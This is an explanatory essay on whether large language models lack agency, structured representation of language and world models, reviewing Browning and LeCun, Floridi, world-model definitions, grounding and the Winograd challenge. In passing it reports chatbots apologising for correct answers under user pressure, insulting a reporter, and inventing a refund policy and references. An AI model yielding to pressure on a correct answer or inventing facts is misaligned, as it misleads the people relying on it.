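# Agency, linguistic structure and world models: what large language models are said to lack

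## How language models work and what the three missing capacities are

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which developers set by training it on text. Critics say that such systems, however fluent, lack agency, a structured representation of language and a picture of the real world. This criticism draws on two texts. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued in *AI and the limits of language*, an August 2022 essay in the magazine Noema, that a system trained on language alone can reach only a shallow understanding. Luciano Floridi argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that language models act successfully without any intelligence or understanding.

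The charge fits neither text exactly. Browning, a philosopher, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, do not discuss agency. Floridi, also a philosopher, grants language models a form of it. So it helps to define each capacity before asking who is right.

### Predicting the next token

Given the unfinished sentence "Anna left her key in the drawer, so she opened the", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. With invented numbers, "drawer" might get 0.64, "door" 0.21 and "box" 0.04, with the remaining 0.11 spread over all other words. During training, the sentence comes from an existing text, so the correct next word is known. If it is "drawer", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. If it were "box", the penalty would be −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. The training procedure then slightly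 changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words. To write new text, the program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again.

A network could arrive at 0.64 in more than one way. Words that have just occurred in a text tend to occur again, and a network that had learned only this regularity would favour "drawer". So would a network that kept some internal record of where the key was. The output looks the same in both cases, and much of the dispute is about which is happening. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a case in which a model turned out to be relying on simple patterns in the wording. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human scores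 on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to give away the right answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

Strictly, a language model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which combines information from different positions in the text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers internal activations. Because the weights stay fixed after training, any information about this particular Anna and this key must be in the activations, which change with each input.

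A single activation can represent a recognisable property of the text. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones.

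Next-token training alone produces a system that continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material. Google, for instance, trained its LaMDA model on general text first and then on dialogue. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole responses and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. An article in Communications of the ACM describes one source of these scores, in which a large team of people rates sample answers and a second network learns to predict their ratings. For some tasks, a mechanical check, such as whether code runs, can replace the raters. Reinforcement learning thus changes what training selects for, from resembling a text to achieving a result. Floridi links the new form of agency that he sees in ChatGPT to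 this step.

### Agency, structure and a world model

"Agency" has a thin sense and a thick one, and people who disagree about language models often use the word in different senses. The thin sense, here called minimal agency, comes from a 2004 paper by Floridi and J. W. Sanders. A minimal agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can adapt the rules it follows. It need not have a mind. A learning thermostat qualifies because it reads the temperature and switches the boiler, starts warming the house at six without being touched, and adjusts its timetable after a few weeks of recording when the household turns up the heating.

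Intentional agency means acting for reasons, based on one's own goals and beliefs. Someone who turns up the heating because she expects guests and thinks they will be cold is an agent in this sense, and she would not turn it up if the guests cancelled. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* comes closer to this sense by reserving the word for systems that things can be "up to". She disagrees with Floridi on two points, doubting both that language models lack intelligence and that they are agents. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), whether "agent" is a misnomer for a system with no intrinsic goals depends largely on how demanding a notion of agency one has in mind.

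A structured representation is an internal state built from reusable parts that stand in definite relations. "The dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" contain the same words, so a list of those words can't distinguish the two events. A reader distinguishes them by putting "dog" and "postman" into different roles. The reader can put any other noun into the same roles, even an unfamiliar one, and so understands from "the glorp bit the wug" that the wug was bitten.

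The two founding texts give the least support to the charge that language models lack linguistic structure. Floridi writes that the models work on the formal structure of texts and not on their meaning, so he concedes a good deal about their ability to handle structure. Browning and LeCun contrast the know-how in a neural network with the older ideal of sentences joined by logical rules, but they do not consider the difference a defect, because they hold that much human knowledge is know-how too. The demand for explicit structure comes from linguistics and from symbolic AI, which built systems out of hand-written rules.

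A world model is an internal state that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged or changes, and that a system uses to predict or act. People rely on one when they cross their own bedroom in the dark. Li and colleagues offer an exact definition, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. Let *w* be the real state of a living room and α(*w*) the image that the robot's camera takes of it. The first part of the robot's network, *f*₁, turns that image into activations. Let φ(*w*) be a drastic simplification of the room, the robot's place on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if some simple function *g* recovers the floor plan from them:

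*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

The function *g* must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could work out the floor plan by itself, without relying on the network to have done so. In practice the match need only be approximate. For a causal world model, Li and colleagues also require that the recovered state help determine what the network does. Researchers test for the state by training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations. They test whether the network uses the state by altering the activations and observing the output.

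Under this definition, perfect performance does not establish that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would credit it with a model of the game. The definition also covers only the present state of the world, while the planning systems that LeCun favours need a model that also predicts how the state will change if the system acts. One researcher can therefore find a world model in a network and another can deny that it has one, without their disagreeing about any fact.

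### Grounding

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or an internal state to the thing it is about. It is easily confused with having a world model, but one can exist with little or none of the other. A street plan with all the names cut off may be accurate, and a reader can work out from it that the shortest way from the church to the river passes the market. But if two towns shared that layout, the plan would fit both equally well. Something outside the plan has to connect it to one of them, such as the surveyor who measured those streets or a walker who holds the plan up at a corner and finds her place on it. Conversely, a small child who points at the moon and says "moon" has connected the word to the thing, with almost no model of how the moon moves.

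The worry about language models is usually that they learn words only through other words. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) cite Stevan Harnad's 1990 comparison with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", which people connect to a sensation but a language model can connect only to other words.

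In an experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a small grid world written out as text. The model then correctly applied direction words that were not in the examples, even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid. It failed when they scrambled the mapping between words and directions. This is what one would expect if the model had already learned from text how the directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to match those relations to the grid. Because the grid was itself text, we learn more from the experiment about how the model relates directions to one another than about any connection between its words and the physical world.

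How much this matters is disputed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the strongest position, arguing that enriching a world model never brings it closer to meaning, because "a world model is a representation without a practice" and what it signifies depends entirely on how people interpret it and take it up. On that view, a perfect score on every test for world models would not help settle the question of meaning.

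### Three systems under one name

People in this debate use "language model" for systems that differ in ways relevant to all three capacities the models are said to lack. Browning and LeCun's essay names GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and LaMDA, the chatbot that a Google engineer declared a person shortly before they wrote. Both systems learned only from text. Floridi wrote about these two, Meta's LLaMA and early ChatGPT. Early ChatGPT was also text-only, but OpenAI had already applied reinforcement learning to it.

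A typical leading model of 2026 has also trained on images and has gone through far more reinforcement learning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that the same kind of network can take in anything developers can write out as a sequence, including video, button presses and the forces at a robot's joints. Browning and LeCun's most quoted sentence is about "a system trained on language alone". Read strictly, it does not apply to a model that also learned from images, so such a model's successes cannot refute it.

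Van Duijn and colleagues describe an AI agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps records and runs the model in a loop. An agent asked to repair a faulty program can write a correction, run it, receive the error message as new input and try again. The agent thus receives feedback on the effects of its outputs, but this feedback is mostly text, and the model's weights don't change unless the developers later train on the record.

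When a language model is part of an agent, it is also unclear whether the criticism applies to the language model or to the whole system. An agent that keeps a map in a file and consults it before each move has a world model in some sense, even if the language model does not. Someone who denies that the language model has a world model and someone who says the whole system has one may therefore both be right.

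### What researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in the computer processing of language in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found little agreement on a list of disputed statements. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The figure rose to 67% for a model with access to images or other non-text data, so a fair number of respondents thought that models needed something besides text to understand language. Half agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important practical problems. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically all such problems, although respondents had guessed on average that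 47% of their colleagues would say so.

These numbers deserve some caution. Mitchell and Krakauer, who cite the 51%, give the number of respondents as 480. That is how many people completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were heavily over-represented, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Agreement might well have been below half in a more representative sample. The organisers also deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two people who gave opposite answers may have agreed about what the models could do.

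None of the statements was about whether language models are agents, but some respondents raised the matter in reply to a statement about catastrophes that AI "decisions" might cause. They objected that AI systems make no decisions of their own, because every such decision goes back to the people who chose the system's training data, design and use.

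## Browning and LeCun: why language alone gives shallow understanding

Two months after the survey closed, Browning and LeCun in effect sided with the respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language. They grant language models some real understanding, but argue that it is shallow and that no amount of further training on text will deepen it, because the limitation lies in language itself, not in neural networks.

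### The argument of the 2022 essay

Browning and LeCun are attacking an old idea: that knowing something means holding the right sentence and grasping how it connects with all the other true ones. If that were so, a machine could learn everything by reading everything, and a machine that always gave the right answers would have to know what it was talking about. The builders of symbolic AI worked on this assumption when they linked up large databases of true sentences by hand. The case against it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

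1. Every way of representing something compresses it, keeping some information and losing the rest. A musical score, a recording and the skill of playing the piece each preserve something different.
2. Language is good at expressing discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them, at a high level of abstraction. It copes badly with irregular shapes, motion, complicated mechanisms and the movements of a surfer. Images, maps and the know-how in a trained neural network (or in a person's muscle memory) hold such information better.
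3. Sentences convey little on their own. People understand them because they already share a nonlinguistic understanding of the situation.
4. A system trained only on language has no body and no lasting world from which to acquire that understanding. It has only more words.
5. Therefore its understanding stays shallow, however long it trains.

Premise 1 applies to every medium, including pictures. For example, language can easily express "either Picasso or Twombly", but a painting can't. For premise 3, Browning and LeCun give the sentence "the box was in the pen". Readers need the context, or some idea of how big boxes and pens are, to work out that the pen is probably a playpen. Browning and LeCun also cite research on how children learn to read. According to this research, a child's understanding of a text depends more on how much they already know about the topic than on the general reading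 strategies that schools often teach.

Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, "even if trained from ...".

### What the essay concedes, and the failures it cites

Browning and LeCun see little point in arguing over whether to use the words "understanding" and "intelligent". They argue that a puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that must regularly predict the right one has to learn how to solve such puzzles. In doing so, it learns to explain a joke or work through a word problem. They compare such a network to a student who has mastered the jargon of a subject without knowing what it is about. They add that this is enough for much conversation, because most of it is small talk.

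They also say that a network works out the background to a sentence from the text around it. A word like "carburetor" occurs almost only in writing about engines, so it indicates the context. This concession weakens premise 3. If a network can get some of the background from text, then knowledge can be nonlinguistic in origin and still be within a text-only system's reach. Browning and LeCun therefore need to explain which knowledge is out of reach and why.

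Browning and LeCun cite a handful of failures as evidence of shallow understanding, but some support their argument better than others. One is that the systems of 2022 could explain long division but not do it. According to premise 2, language represents discrete symbols and fixed rules well. Long division consists of exactly these, and textbooks spell out every step, so the limits of language can't explain why a model failed at it.

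Another failure was that the systems had an attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph. Developers choose how much text a network can take in at once, and they have since increased it many times over. The short memory also partly explains a third failure, that users could trick a system into accepting views that contradicted what it had accepted a few minutes earlier. Browning and LeCun themselves say the trick works when the earlier remark is too many steps back.

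Browning and LeCun's best example is a system that explains which words are offensive and then uses them. The system can state a rule without being able to act on it, and this gap is the subject of their essay. A more mundane explanation, however, is that next-token training rewards whatever people have written, including many insults.

### Can much text supply what one sentence leaves out?

The argument is weakest where it concludes "never". Its premises are about what sentences can convey to a reader, but its conclusion is about what a network could extract from billions of them. To connect the two, Browning and LeCun must also assume that whatever a single sentence leaves out is missing from all sentences taken together.

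Maps are a fair test of this premise, because Browning and LeCun list them among the nonlinguistic ways of representing things. Suppose an island has 100 villages and a text about it contains only sentences like "Aldbury is four miles from Corley". A reader would learn almost nothing about the island's layout from one such sentence. But the distances between three villages fix a triangle, and if the three don't lie in a straight line, a fourth village's distances to them fix its position. A reader who continued this way could draw the whole map.

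A map of *n* villages has 2*n* coordinates. Three of these numbers only fix the map's position and rotation on the table, so 2*n* − 3 numbers describe the layout. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances between pairs of villages. For 100 villages, there are 197 unknown numbers and 4,950 sentences giving distances, so the reader could still draw the map if many of the sentences were missing.

Next-token training could also reward a network for finding the map. A network that had worked out the layout could give the right distance between two villages that the training text never mentioned together, while one that had only memorised the sentences would have no basis for an answer. Only experiments can show whether real networks do this, and real text is far vaguer and less reliable than a table of distances. But the example shows that the further premise is not true in general.

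However many sentences about distances the reader saw, they couldn't tell whether a map of the island or its mirror image was right, because both have exactly the same distances. More text makes up for lost information only when the loss varies from sentence to sentence.

The argument would therefore succeed if deep understanding depended on something that all text leaves out. Shapes are a poor candidate, because Browning and LeCun count programming languages as language, and a program can specify a coastline to any precision. A surfer's small adjustments of balance are a better candidate, since surfers can't put most of them into words, although text about falls, boards and anatomy would narrow down what the adjustments must be. The feeling of being tickled may be the best candidate.

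Skill is different from information. A network that had learned every fact about surfing would still have no body to surf with. How much this matters depends on what "deep understanding" means. Browning and LeCun describe it as what humans acquire by watching the world, exploring it, experimenting and dealing with other people. If this is a definition, it excludes text-only systems, and no experiment is relevant. If it is a claim about how people happen to acquire certain abilities, another kind of system might acquire the same abilities differently, and experiments can test this. On the second reading, the premises support only a weaker conclusion, that text is an inefficient source for much of what people know and may be useless for some of it.

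### The Winograd test

Experiments need a test, and for some years researchers thought they had a good one. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011, naming it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. The best-known pair of sentences is this:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

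In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. The program gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what the pronoun refers to. A simple trick like always picking the most recently mentioned noun would be right about one sentence of the pair and wrong about the other, so on average it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve from word meanings alone. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the example of women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so that pair is not allowed.

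That seemed to leave common sense, such as the knowledge that a thing won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. Many people thought a machine would need a lot of such knowledge. Bennett, in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, concluded that resolving just one schema takes a rich inventory of kinds of things, detailed common-sense knowledge and special-purpose methods of inference.

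At the first competition, in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences with a pretrained language model, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Few people thought that these systems had common sense. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Ernest Davis, who composed most of the schemas, that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and his colleagues, who include Davis, admit that Hofstadter was right.

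Hofstadter thought the test was too narrow. Browning and LeCun (2023) go further in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They argue that resolving pronouns looked like a test of common sense only to people who shared symbolic AI's view of how understanding language relates to knowing things. Without that view, the schemas test only competence with language. The same is true of every other linguistic test, so none is likely to reveal much about common sense or genuine intelligence.

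Some evidence suggests that the models of that period fell short even of competence with language. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) used WinoGrande, a much larger successor to Levesque's test in which the model fills in a blank. The researchers rephrased each sentence so that the blank came at the end while the information stayed the same. Every model they tested did worse on the rephrased sentences. The largest Llama 2 model, from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest from 69% to 58%, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers found little sign that memorised test sentences had inflated the original scores. A change of word order should not confuse a reader who pictures the trophy and the suitcase, or any competent speaker. However, some of the drop may come from a change in scoring. For the original sentences, the researchers measured the probability the model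 gave to the words after the blank, and for the rephrased ones, the probability it gave to the answer itself. The models are also several generations old.

If no linguistic test can reveal common sense, as the 2023 position holds, then nothing a text-only model writes can count against the claim that its understanding is shallow. Yet the 2022 essay treats such models' writing, including their contradictory answers, as evidence for that claim. This is defensible up to a point, since a student who can't answer the exam questions hasn't understood the subject, while one who can may still have crammed. But if good answers can never weaken the claim, it needs some other kind of test, such as building something or finding a way around an unfamiliar house. A text-only system can't take such a test until somebody connects it to a body, and then a failure might be due to the connection. *Do Large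 Language Models Understand Us?* argues the opposite, that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Browning and LeCun can resist this only by saying what observation, other than more text, would change their minds.

### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he discusses what he thinks language models still lack. His complaint has shifted from what language leaves out to how these models learn and produce answers.

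LeCun starts from a difference between predicting text and predicting video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Size can't be the whole obstacle, since a paragraph also has too many possible continuations to list, and a language model handles them by predicting one token at a time. Developers have tried the same with video by cutting each frame into small squares and treating the squares like words. LeCun says that this doesn't work very well, though he gives no figures. He argues that most of the detail in a future frame is not in the earlier frames, so making a network predict all of it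 is wasted effort. He wants systems that drop the unpredictable detail and predict only a summary, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

LeCun's other main complaint is about planning, which needs the kind of world model that predicts the results of actions:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action and *F* is the model. A system with a good *F* can plan by starting from the present state, trying out different sequences of actions inside the model and choosing one that ends in the goal state. It can therefore deal with situations it wasn't trained for. According to LeCun, a pure language model does no such search and produces one token after another without comparing alternatives. Some systems do generate many answers and use a second network to choose the best, but LeCun calls this a very primitive form of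 search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. He also thinks the search should run in an abstract space rather than in words, because that is how people do it.

He also argues that developers can improve their models by training them on experts' answers, but can't cover every possible question because there are infinitely many. Sooner or later, a user asks an unusual version of a question, and a system that had seemed brilliant gives a foolish reply. The drop in scores on rephrased Winograd sentences is a mild example.

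The 2026 argument does not depend on the claim that text leaves things out, so the map of the island does not rebut it. A system might recover the whole layout from text and still have no procedure for planning a route. Unlike the 2022 argument, it also covers models trained on images, at least if they learn by predicting every detail. But it is narrower in that LeCun sets aside every system that searches among candidate answers, so his verdict on pure language models does not settle what a language model combined with search, tools and reinforcement learning can do. He supports the claim that such search is too primitive with an analogy to human thought, not an experiment.

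For at least ten years, LeCun had trained networks to predict video, hoping they would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text. He therefore accepts that a network can discover the structure of its material by predicting it. The open question is how much of the world's structure is also present in text. He has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but he believes this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs as well as greater scale.

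### Conforming to norms without being bound by them

A system with a perfect world model might still not care what it told anyone. Browning and LeCun discuss this possibility in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, a March 2023 essay written after chatbots had called a reporter ugly and declared their love to strangers.

Much everyday talk follows a loose script, such as the one for ordering in a restaurant. The script rests more on social norms than on words, which is why tourists can order by pointing. Norms differ from conventions because people punish those who break them, whether by gossip, avoidance or public shaming, so speakers have something to lose. Browning and LeCun argue that chatbots conform to norms, since the text they learned from mostly does, but are not bound by them. A slightly different prompt may lead a chatbot to repeat a conspiracy theory that it also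 learned from the internet. The chatbot has no goals of its own in the conversation and no reputation to defend. It may even apologise for a correct answer if the user says it was wrong.

This argument amounts to denying that chatbots have intentional agency. It doesn't depend on any claim about the limits of language, because a chatbot trained on video would have no more reputation to lose than one trained on text. Someone who accepts the argument has no reason to expect cameras or robot arms to solve the problem.

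*Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* distinguishes conforming to a norm from being accountable under it. An accountable agent can break norms, as long as others can get it to see the error and respond appropriately. Conforming isn't enough, because the action must also come from the agent in the right way, for instance through a process that responds to reasons. By this standard, the rude outbursts are weak evidence that the chatbot isn't accountable, since accountable people have them too. The apology for a correct answer is better evidence, because the chatbot gave way to pressure when it had made no error.

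*Personhood and AI* (Browning, 2024) is subtitled "Why large language models don't understand us". In a 2023 essay, Browning and LeCun argued that human speech grows out of social life, and that a system with no stake in social life doesn't grasp why people talk as they do. But it is possible to understand a norm without having a stake in it. A good confidence trickster knows what will make people trust him and what would make an honest person ashamed, though he feels no shame himself. He does, however, have aims of his own, which Browning and LeCun say a chatbot lacks.

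## Floridi: successful action without intelligence

Although ChatGPT has no aims of its own, Floridi credits it with a form of agency "never seen before". His motto for it is *agere sine intelligere*, Latin for acting without understanding.

Floridi compares ChatGPT with a sea wave to explain what is new about it. A wave changes the beach but can't learn to change it better, whereas ChatGPT can improve at what it does. In the past, people encountered that ability only in animals and other people, or believed they encountered it in gods and spirits.

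### What makes something an agent

Agency here has the minimal sense that Floridi and Sanders (2004) introduced in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* to explain how software could do good or harm without having a mind. Its three conditions are interactivity, autonomy (changing state without a stimulus) and adaptability (changing the rules by which the state changes).

Whether something meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer considers. Floridi and Sanders call such a set of features a level of abstraction. When describing the same car, a collector will mention its previous owners, a mechanic its engine and an insurer the price of its spare parts.

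Their example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position that may come up on its turn, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes one bead for each move played. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of the same colour for each move played, and after a win, three. If a box starts with one bead for each of three moves, each move has a probability of 1/3. After one win, the move played has four of the six beads, so its probability is 2/3.

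Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent with moves that nobody can fully predict. At this level Menace is interactive and autonomous, but there is no sign that it adapts. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it lose less and less, so at that level it meets all three conditions and is an agent. Someone who can see the boxes and the rule book sees beads being added and removed by a fixed procedure. At that level Menace never changes its rules, so it is not an agent.

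The same goes for a chatbot. It is clearly interactive, since a message changes its state and its reply may change what the user does next. Its autonomy is more doubtful, because a plain chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it. Once prompted, though, it may produce hundreds of tokens, each of which changes its state without further input, and it may answer the same prompt differently the next day. The grounds for calling Menace autonomous are no better. The chatbot appears adaptable to a user who asks for less jargon and sees it follow a new rule for the rest of the conversation, but an engineer who can see the weights sees one fixed function applied to a longer and longer text. The chatbot is therefore an agent at the user's level but not at the engineer's.

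Floridi denies that this makes agency a matter of taste, because some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. But people disagree about the purpose. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* separates being a source of good or evil from being responsible for it, so a program or a company can count as a moral agent without free will or mental states. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies that the designer's view matters as well as the user's. From the designer's view, an agent that follows a table it can't modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. A released chatbot with fixed weights is close to that case.

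The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Figà-Talamanca points out in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacle meets them. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. When a tentacle fetches an object, its own nerves determine where it bends. It keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off. Yet its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. Figà-Talamanca thinks the behaviour of AI systems likewise makes sense only in relation to the people who use them or to some wider system.

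Floridi could accept that the tentacle is an agent at a level of abstraction that includes only the tentacle. Calling ChatGPT an agent would then tell us little, and it wouldn't show that ChatGPT is more like a person than a tentacle. Stricter definitions of agency avoid this result.

The tentacle is also relevant to Floridi's remark about learning. He notes that ChatGPT improved greatly on GPT-3 when OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning, which he describes as machine learning's approach to "solving agency". But the learning happened during training, which OpenAI ran, and stopped when the training ended. Only the model and the company that retrains it, taken together, learn to make a better difference over the years.

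### The evidence that intelligence is missing

Floridi lists failures from early 2023 as evidence that large language models lack intelligence. Google's chatbot Bard gave wrong information in a demonstration, and Google lost over $100 billion in stock value. Models invented references when they had no answer, and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, including the numbers in crochet patterns. Floridi stresses that such systems are brittle, meaning that their performance collapses all at once rather than declining gradually as questions get harder.

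In his own example, Floridi asked the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The answer is Laura, because her mother has only one daughter. He called ChatGPT's reply "kindly idiotic".

One question to one version of one chatbot is weak evidence about language models in general. Floridi partly concedes this when he says that the answer may already have changed, and he compares most such errors to security holes that stay open only until someone finds them. He also thought ChatGPT's summary of *The Divine Comedy* was better than a mediocre student's, though it ran over the 50 words he had asked for. He finds the common comparison with parrots only partly right, because language models combine what they have learned in new ways. They remind him more of lazy students who assemble a coherent essay from a dozen references without having understood much.

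Intelligent people also get riddles wrong, so if success doesn't count as evidence of intelligence, it is hard to see why failure should count so heavily against it. Floridi's argument depends mostly on his claim that the models operate on the form of a text and not on its meaning, which he states in the editorial without much argument. He doesn't define intelligence either, but lists it alongside understanding, reflecting and grasping, as if a system had to have all of them or none. A reader who takes intelligence to be the ability to solve unfamiliar problems could accept everything he reports and still call ChatGPT intelligent to some degree.

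He has kept to this position since. Public Seminar (2025) introduced a conversation with him as one about why solving a puzzle is still not the same as understanding it. Browning and LeCun, by contrast, took success at puzzles as a sign of some understanding. According to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice of one of his talks, the practical lesson is to drop the debate about whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are and what their presence requires of people.

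In a February 2025 paper, Floridi put the position in terms of the "multiple realisability of agency". Philosophers call a capacity multiply realisable if very different things can have it, as both a pendulum and a quartz crystal can keep time. On this thesis, a program can be a new kind of agent without sharing whatever makes people agents. But many philosophers have used the same idea to argue that a machine could have a mind, so Floridi needs a reason why agency can exist in silicon but understanding can't.

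### Two routes to a statement about the world

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) compares how a person and a language model each get from a question to statements about the world. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how arrows between objects combine.

They identify the content of a statement, a proposition, with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Snow is white" is then the set of all worlds where snow is white. If *W* is the set of possible worlds, the set of all its subsets, Pred(*W*), contains every proposition. *H* is the set of situations that a person with a question might be in, including what she already knows. *C* is everything people have written. The human route is

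*H* → *C* → Pred(*W*)

The person consults some texts and interprets them. The model route is longer:

*H* → *C*′ → *G* × *C*′ → *O* → Pred(*W*)

The person writes a prompt, which becomes a string of tokens in *C*′. A trained model, one member of the set *G*, receives the prompt and produces an output in *O*, which the person interprets. On this account, the model contributes nothing to the interpretation. "Paris" is a string of five letters until somebody reads it as an answer about France. The arrows are relations, so one starting point can lead to several results, which allows for different phrasings of a question and for randomness in the model's replies.

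For a situation *h*, let *P*_human(*h*) be the set of propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable texts, and *P*_AI(*h*) the set that the user reads off the model's output. The model is free of hallucination in that situation if

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

that is, if everything in the model's set is also in the human set. Suppose Alice asks for the primary inputs of photosynthesis. The human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. Floridi and colleagues would classify some possible replies as follows:

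| Model's reply | *P*_AI(*h*) | Inside the human set? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and carbon dioxide | {light, CO₂} | Yes | Sound, but incomplete |
| Light, carbon dioxide and soil | {light, CO₂, soil} | No | Hallucination |
| A refusal to answer | ∅ (the empty set) | Yes | Sound |

If they had required the two sets to be equal, the first reply would have failed for omitting water.

Hallucination in this sense means saying something unsupported, whether or not it is true. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and it would have failed the test even if it had also given the real one. A customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna also fails if it correctly answers a programming question, because the company's documents don't cover programming. Conversely, a model that repeats a false statement passes if the statement belongs to the human set.

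An ambiguous prompt needs a stricter test, because it doesn't show which situation the user is in. A reply is safe only if it belongs to the human set for every situation that could have led to that prompt. One person might type "What is the capital of Georgia?" thinking of the country, and another might type it thinking of the American state. The human sets are {Tbilisi} and {Atlanta}, which have no member in common, so a cautious model would have to return either nothing or a question about what the user meant.

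The inclusion that Floridi and colleagues call "entailment" is not quite logical entailment. For example, "Photosynthesis has at least two inputs" follows from the facts in Alice's set but isn't in the set as they write it. If the human set contains only what texts state, a correct inference, or even a correct proof of a new theorem, can count as a hallucination. If it also contains everything that follows from the texts, the proof is sound, and a model can reach supported conclusions that no person has drawn. The phrase "suitably idealised human could draw" fits the second reading better. On that reading, language models could discover more than the description of them as pattern-completers suggests.

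### Is the missing arrow shown or assumed?

The diagram has another arrow, *x*: *H* → *W*, which stands for experience and has no counterpart for the model. It maps a person's state to the set of worlds compatible with that state. For someone unsure about the colour of snow, the set might contain one world with white snow and another with grey.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models bypass the problem of grounding rather than solve it. The models rely on texts by people who had already connected words to things by seeing, handling and talking about them. A model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that it is. A person can check the sentence "snow is white" by looking at snow, but a language model can't.

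They say the diagram formally shows this, but the arrow is missing because they didn't draw it, and category theory didn't require them to leave it out. They also deliberately left out the workings of the brain and the statistical workings of the model, and an analysis at that level of abstraction can't reveal whether something inside a model is connected to the world. They say in a footnote that the experience arrow plays a mainly conceptual role. The diagram states their view clearly, but they need a separate argument for it.

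The human route runs from the question through texts to propositions, so it doesn't use the experience arrow either. Alice knows that leaves take in carbon dioxide because she read it, and she has probably never watched it happen. Floridi and colleagues accept that a person can be connected to Paris by reading reliable documents or by belonging to a community whose members have been there. The model trains on many of the same documents. If reading connects Alice to Paris but training doesn't connect the model, the difference must lie in something Alice brings to the text.

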